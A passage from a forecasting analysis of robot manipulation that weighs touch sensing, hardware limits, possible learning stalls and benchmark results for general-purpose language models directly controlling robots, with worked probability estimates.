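The evidence for Brooks's point about preparing the signal is mixed. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), simply adding touch readings to the model's input raised success from 59% to 69%. Better ways of combining touch with vision, along with training to predict future touch, raised it to 95%, a larger gain than the touch readings alone gave. But Yang and colleagues got large gains with a very crude method. They turned their touch readings into small grey pictures and fed them to a network originally trained on photographs. Each of their pads has 512 sensing points, about half the number of receptors in a single human fingertip.

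Robots may not need to wear touch sensors themselves. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes using a model with touch to teach a model with only cameras. In simulation, the camera-only student reached 77.5% success, compared with 61.5% for a similar model without the teacher and 79.5% for the teacher. On four real tasks, the same training raised success from 50% to 72.5%. If this holds more widely, it would support Brooks's view that the training data need touch, but he would be wrong if he thinks every working robot needs it too.

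Force is easier to add than touch, because most robot arms already measure the current in their motors. *FACTR 2* estimates contact force by subtraction:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}=K I-\hat\tau_{\text{free}}$$

Multiplying the motor's current by a constant gives the total turning force at a joint. A small network predicts the force the arm would need to make the same movement through empty air, and the rest of the total must come from contact. The network needs ten minutes of recordings and one minute of training. The method works on a $2,500 arm and lets the operator feel the estimated contact force through the controls, which removes one of the four limits Holson listed in 2025.

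Touch data are scarce today mainly because few companies have collected them, so a lack of touch data is unlikely to stall robot learning permanently. But the millions of hours of video without touch data that companies are now recording could be less useful than they hope.

### Heat, wear and hand strength

More data can't make a motor stronger. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current:

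$$\text{heat}=I^2R=\left(\frac{\tau}{K}\right)^2R$$

Here $R$ is the electrical resistance and $\tau$ the turning force. Squeezing twice as hard produces four times as much heat, and a motor small enough to fit in a finger has little room to shed it. The Unitree G1's cooling breaks show that whole humanoids have this problem too. Learning can help a little by teaching the robot to grip no harder than necessary. In the *FACTR 2* user study, people who could feel the contact force wiped a surface with less effort, and a robot that learned from them might do the same. But learning wouldn't enable a robot to hammer a nail if its motor were too weak.

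Wear matters more as robots leave the laboratory. If folding a towel takes ten grasps, a robot folding 2,200 towels a day closes its gripper about eight million times a year. Simple two-jaw grippers can withstand that much use, and Brooks notes that one manufacturer sells over 1,000 varieties of them. But he says nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industry. Part of the difficulty is the number of joints. If each joint has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a hand with 22 joints, like the one Holson worked with in 2008, has a 20% chance of at least one failing that month.

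Touch sensors also wear out. Yang and colleagues found that a new pad gives different readings from the one it replaces, so a model trained on the old pad could perform worse with the new one. *FACTR 2* notes that soft sensors often can't withstand the larger forces at the end of an arm, and that conventional force sensors sometimes cost more than the arm. A company that adds touch to improve dexterity may therefore make its robots less reliable at first.

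Designers can sometimes change the task instead. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction grippers developed together, until robots could pick up most parcels without fingers. Homes are harder to redesign, though a duvet cover with a zip on three sides would probably cost less than a better robot hand.

Hardware limits can look like a learning stall, because in both cases success levels off however much data the developer adds. The teleoperation test suggested earlier for Robocurve's bottles can tell them apart. If an expert steering the same robot does no better than the model, the result shouldn't count as evidence of a learning stall.

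### Signs that a stall has begun

The published measurements give a starting point for each sign:

| What to track | Latest result | What a stall would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | Still falling after eight months of training (GEN-1.5, August 2026) | Level through a tenfold increase in data, in larger models too |
| Success on unfamiliar tasks from one example | 59% of short tasks (Generalist); 66% of steps (Skild) | Less than a fifth fewer failures after a tenfold increase |
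| Robot data needed for 99% success on a simple task | About one hour (GEN-1, April 2026) | No fall over the next two generations of models |
| Plug insertion with touch and cameras | 50% (Yang and colleagues, November 2026) | Little better with a large pretrained model, although an expert steering the robot succeeds |

The first row is the easiest to measure but matters least, because error can keep falling while robots still fail at the same moments. The second row should get the most weight, as long as every model is tested on the same tasks.

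A stall might first appear as a lack of published results, because companies choose what to publish and have little reason to report that their models have stopped improving. Release dates are a poor substitute for those results. Physical Intelligence released π0, π0.5, π\*0.6 and π0.7 about six months apart between October 2024 and April 2026, and had listed no successor by mid-October 2026. The gap could reflect a stall, or the company could have been busy opening its models to outside developers, which it did that month. Independent testers who run old and new models on the same tasks would notice a stall much sooner.

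None of these signs is visible yet. Data and computing could increase about tenfold once more by the end of 2028, and a fair estimate is a 15% chance that progress in learning unfamiliar tasks will stall despite it. For work that depends on contact a camera can't see, such as plugging in cables, 30% seems more reasonable, because companies have only begun to collect touch data. Both numbers are judgments, and one good study of a large pretrained model that uses touch could change the second a lot.

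A forecast can include this risk directly. Suppose that a stall would halve the chance of dependable bed-making robots by the end of 2035. If the 29% forecast assumes no stall, a 15% risk lowers it to

$$0.85\times 29\%+0.15\times 14.5\%\approx 27\%$$

That is a smaller change than a one-year error in the delay between a demo and a product would make.

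## What general-purpose language models change

A stall in learning from robot data would matter less if robots could get their skills from another source, and in September 2026 they partly did. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot and outscored 40 published robot models on RoboDojo without being fine-tuned for the benchmark's tasks. Forecasters who followed only robot models had little reason to expect this result.

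### Choosing one position at a time

Under direct control, the language model picks each of the robot's movements itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe a typical version. If the job is to pick up a pair of scissors, the model starts with the instruction, a description of the task and some notes on the robot, then repeats four steps:

1. The model receives three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the position, angle and opening of both grippers.
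2. It names a target for one or both grippers, such as a point above the scissors, with the gripper open and facing straight down.
3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target, works out the joint angles and moves the arm.
4. The model receives new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, and chooses again.

A run ends when the simulator detects success, the model gives up, or the robot uses up its 100 turns or its movement allowance. The model gets no depth readings, so it must estimate distances from flat images.

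The feedback in the fourth step compensates for a lot of error in perception and movement. Zhang and colleagues interfered with eight pick-up runs that Astra normally completes. Astra still succeeded in all eight when the camera images were upside down, and in three when software shifted every movement by about 10 cm in a random direction.

A general-purpose language model that controls a robot directly makes a decision every few seconds at best, but it can use whatever else it has learned, including arithmetic and the rules of mahjong. A vision-language-action model (VLA) such as π0 works much faster, at up to 50 movements a second.

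Two approaches fall between these methods. The language model can write a short program that finds the scissors, lowers the gripper and checks whether it has closed on something, without calling the model again. Or it can supervise a VLA, which proposes movements for the language model to accept, change or replace.

### Anthropic's experiments in July 2026

Two months before the Astra results, direct control still worked badly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from Anthropic and other companies on simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks under direct control, and several completed none.

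Locating objects seems to have been a large part of the problem. The researchers added a small red cross to the wrist-camera image that the model could move to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a ten-task subset from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects hardly helped.

Language models did much better supervising a VLA than controlling the robot directly, but all of them did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview overrode the VLA too often. However, it succeeded in a significant share of attempts at three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, so its interventions helped when a task was outside the VLA's training.

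The models had more trouble controlling legged robots than robot arms. No model got a simulated humanoid up from the floor. A real four-legged robot already had a controller for walking, but no model could get it to complete a lap of the office corridors. One model steered the robot toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Another walked the robot into a small trash can and dragged the can for a couple of metres.

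A forecaster who read these results in July could reasonably have predicted that useful direct control was several years away. Berman and colleagues were more optimistic because newer models were better at adjusting their strategy after a failure.

### The RoboDojo test of September 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. Its partial-credit score was 28.97 out of 100, and it fully succeeded in 22.5% of runs. DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard on 10 September, scored 24.90 and fully succeeded in 19.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the same instructions and control software as Astra, scored 1.13 and fully succeeded in 0.9%.

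Success varied greatly between groups of tasks:

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot model in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Average of groups | 22.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

Astra's overall lead depends on the Open group, where the robot has no recorded examples of the task. Without that group, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also had the advantage of instructions that described each task and how the benchmark awards partial credit. The robot models didn't get this text, although it's doubtful that most of them could have used it.

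Individual tasks show the difference between knowing what to do and doing it. Astra arranged number blocks to make the largest number in 60% of runs, while no robot model reached 5%. In a mahjong task, it could pick the right tile from its own collection but never completed the task. The best robot model completed it 90% of the time. Astra almost never built a tower of blocks, and in one run it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

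### Real robots are less forgiving

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots but stopped early because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept records of 33 trials on 12 tasks, and the robot fully succeeded in only one, where it stacked some bowls. The 3% success rate is a poor estimate of what Astra can do because it covers only the records that remain from an unfinished test. In Robocurve's tests, the stronger language models stacked bowls at least 70% of the time.

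A larger set of real trials was more encouraging. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes Astra controlling eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without examples of the tasks. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug across three robots. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) report 40% success across their own real tasks. Simple picking and placing was again the most reliable.

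One of these trials shows an advantage over imitation learning. A robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the wrist holding the flower couldn't see the opening. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, then put the flower in. With a single arm, Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. Recorded examples rarely include moving the free arm to get a better view, because the person steering the robot can usually look at the vase directly.

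The same study found that real hardware limits how often the robot can retry. A hard knock can trigger a protective stop that the model can't clear. Motors also heat up, and the torso of one wheeled robot overheated in both attempts to collect flowers. Astra can't directly sense how hard the motors are working, so it can keep repeating a movement that strains them.

### Adding code, examples or a VLA

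Within weeks, several groups had improved on plain direct control. The most useful comparison is in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which tests several combinations on RoboDojo:

| Set-up | Success | Tokens used by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra, direct control | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
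| Astra reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra, direct control, with notes made from recorded examples | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Notes and review of π0.5 | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

The direct-control result is seven points below Zhang and colleagues' result with the same model. Differences in set-up can therefore shift results by more than Astra's original three-point lead over DM0.5, so it is safer to compare results within a study than between studies.

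Reviewing four movements at a time scored ten points higher than direct control and used hardly any more tokens. Setting subgoals for π0.5 without checking its movements was no better than using π0.5 alone, so the benefit comes from the checking. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a similar gain. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 26% of runs alone and 48% when it supervised π0.5, which produced about 86% of the movements in the supervised runs. On RoboLab, where π0.5 had not been trained on the tasks, Astra did slightly better alone than when it supervised π0.5.

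In July, Berman and colleagues found that supervision made a VLA worse on familiar tasks. Astra is probably a better supervisor than the models they tested, but π0.5 also fails at most RoboDojo tasks, so Astra had fewer successful movements to disrupt.

Evidence conflicts on whether examples help. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example of the same task with the objects arranged differently, its success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with a written description. The drop with images could be chance, but the drop with text is too large for that. When Zhou, Hou and colleagues tested five LIBERO-Plus tasks, success rose from 64% to 86% with images, written steps and the recorded movements together, but fell to 46% with only the first and last images. Perhaps a bare example leads the model to copy positions that are wrong for the new scene, while fuller guidance shows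 it what to adapt, though nobody has tested this directly.

Allowing more movement made the biggest difference. With notes from examples and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo reached 81.9%, about three times its rate at the normal limit. Most of the runs that had been cut off were therefore still recoverable. But the average run took more than three hours, and a real robot, unlike a simulated one, could overheat or break something expensive in that time.

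Writing code produced a large gain without the long runs. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave Astra a small library of commands, such as locating a named object or moving a gripper along a straight line. Astra combined these into short programs that checked their own progress. It succeeded in 51.6% of runs within the normal step limit, without a VLA or recorded examples.

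| Group | Direct control | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4.0% | 37.3% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Open | 31.0% | 64.0% |

Code explains only part of the improvement, because Si and colleagues also gave Astra a separate network for picking out objects and let it reason for longer. Their system never pressed a button a given number of times, perhaps because it couldn't tell whether a press had registered. Direct control succeeded at that task in five of ten runs.

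### The leapfrog argument

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), published on 17 August, shortly before the first Astra results, suggested that such a gain was possible. It argues that robot companies have benefited little from each new frontier model because the small language models inside their robots already understand instructions and recognise objects well enough. Above some level of ability, however, a frontier model might control robots itself or greatly improve how people train them. Either would bypass the usual route of collecting more robot data, so forecasts based on robotics scaling laws could underestimate the speed of progress.

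The argument is plausible partly because frontier models were trained with about a hundred times as much computing power as the largest manipulation models, according to Epoch AI. A company that connects its robot to a frontier model benefits from that computing without paying for the training run. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* adds that any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for such models, so an improvement in the models might spread quickly to existing robots.

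The prediction about control came true within weeks. The jump from 0.9% with GPT-5.5 to 22.5% with Astra is consistent with a threshold, but there are too few models to tell a threshold from a steep but steady rise. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from outside robotics. If OpenAI trained Astra on robot tasks, as Playground suggests AI companies now do, some of its skill came from robot data.

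There is less evidence for the route through better training. Berman and colleagues had language models train their own controllers by trial and error on simple tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when they wrote a control program.

Direct control also lost its lead, whereas "leapfrog" suggests a lasting one. Si and colleagues record that by 9 October it had fallen to tenth on RoboDojo's public leaderboard. Seven of the nine entries above it were robot-specific models, and the other two combined a robot model with a more general one. The leader, a robot-specific model called VPP2, succeeded in 32.3% of runs. By November, the top two official entries, Auriga and GO-3 Nano Preview, both relied on a general-purpose agent, and one paired it with a robot model. So far, combining general-purpose and robot-specific models looks stronger than using either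 alone.

### What a trend would have missed

A forecast based only on the trend in robot models would have been much further off on some tasks than on others. On RoboDojo's average, Astra beat the best robot model by three points, which ordinary progress might have achieved in a month or two. In the Open group, the best success rate rose from 4.4% to 31%, an almost tenfold increase in the odds of success. If the odds double every five months, as on Playground's slower trend, that jump equals about 16 months of progress.

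The robot models then also did much better than that trend. By 9 October one of them, Awomo-0.5, succeeded in 22.9% of Open runs, which brought robot models most of the way to Astra's figure in a month. RoboDojo was only three months old, so developers may still have been learning how to do well on it. Even so, a forecaster who had added 16 months of progress for Astra and assumed that robot models would take that long to catch up would have been wrong again.

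Following language models instead would hardly have helped. In July, their best result at direct control was 5.5% on LIBERO, an easier benchmark on which a simple lookup of recorded movements scores 92%. The detailed results did contain signs of coming progress, since newer models were getting further before they failed and one small aid to vision had increased the success rate fivefold.

Gains from other fields aren't unusual in robotics. Since 2023 roboticists have adopted a technique from image generators, networks pretrained on web text and images, and now complete language models. Three in about four years is a rate of 0.75 a year, which gives about a 53% chance of another in the next twelve months:

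$$1-e^{-0.75}\approx 0.53$$

This figure is very rough because it counts only borrowings that turned out to matter and has no clear rule for what qualifies. It is still a better guess than zero, which forecasters assume when they fit a trend to robot models alone.

One way to use this is to forecast the robot-specific route first, then add the chance that something else succeeds if that route fails. Suppose a forecaster gives robot models a 40% chance of doing an unfamiliar task by some date, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a general-purpose model would manage it if they didn't. The combined forecast is

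$$0.40+0.60\times 0.20=0.52$$

The same reasoning applies to the risk of a stall. The earlier estimate was a 15% chance that more robot data and computing would stop helping with unfamiliar tasks. If there is a one-in-three chance that general-purpose models would keep progress going anyway, the chance that progress stalls falls to 10%. There is less reason to lower the 30% estimate for plugging in cables and similar work, because language models are weakest there.

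It would also help to test every new frontier model on the same few robot tasks, including some that all current models fail. This costs much less than training a robot model, and it would show any sudden rise in success rates from zero within days of a release.

### Slowness, cost, precision and fast contact

The most obvious limit is speed. On RoboDojo, the normal step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* the average run took 55 minutes of computing. Most direct-control runs would therefore exceed Holson's tenfold time allowance even when they succeeded. With the same model, Zhou, Hou and colleagues needed 28 minutes per run, and Si and colleagues' programs took under 13 minutes. Much of the delay therefore comes from how people connect the model to the robot, which is fairly easy to improve.

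Costs are falling too. Si and colleagues paid about $2.40 per run, or roughly $4.65 per success, for short jobs such as stacking blocks. That is far too expensive for a household, but on other simulated benchmarks their programs used 65% fewer input tokens than a version that called the same commands one at a time. They also trained a small open model to write the programs. Its success rate on tasks it had not trained on rose from 19% to 44%, which suggests that some robots won't need a frontier model.

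Precision has improved a lot in simulation, mainly through code and better measurements. Adding depth readings to Si and colleagues' system raised its Precision success from 37% to 41%. Touch helped even more in Zhou, Hou and colleagues' tests on five contact-heavy simulated tasks. Astra succeeded in 14% of runs with cameras alone, 30% with pictures from the touch sensors, and 50% when the same forces were written out as numbers. But it succeeded only 11% of the time on a new set of tasks that require turning and moving an object together. Real contact is also harder than simulated contact, as the 11 failed plug insertions illustrate.

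Tasks that involve fast contact will probably take longest to solve. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot directly requires about 83 decisions a second, while language models that answer without reasoning first make 0.2 to 0.4. If models doubled in speed every year, they would take about eight years to become the required 200 to 400 times faster. Models that reason first are even slower. In Galbot's walking test, each of Astra's decisions took 40 seconds on average, so half a minute of movement required nearly three hours of computing. None of its five attempts reached the goal.

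Even slow jobs can include steps that must be done quickly. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running while Astra computed its next action, it correctly chose to turn off the burner once an egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and the burner stayed on until about 90 seconds after the egg was ready, by which time the egg had charred.

The usual way around this is to have a separate controller handle the fast movements. On a real humanoid, Astra gave instructions to the robot's existing walking controller and completed a simple turn-and-approach task in all three trials. Astra can also write the fast controller in advance. Zhang and colleagues had it write a program that played the piano with two simulated hands, sending the joints a new command every twentieth of a second. After 33 attempts, the program played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with an accuracy score of 0.90 out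 of 1. A Chopin excerpt scored only 0.60 after 150 attempts.

That approach might eventually work for Holson's egg-catching task. The egg is in the air for less than a second, so a model that needs at least two and a half seconds per decision can't control the catch as it happens. It could write a catching program and practise with it beforehand, but a skill learned this way can be narrow. Without further practice, the piano program played an unfamiliar scale in C major just as well as it played the original tune, but scored only 0.56 on the same scale in D.
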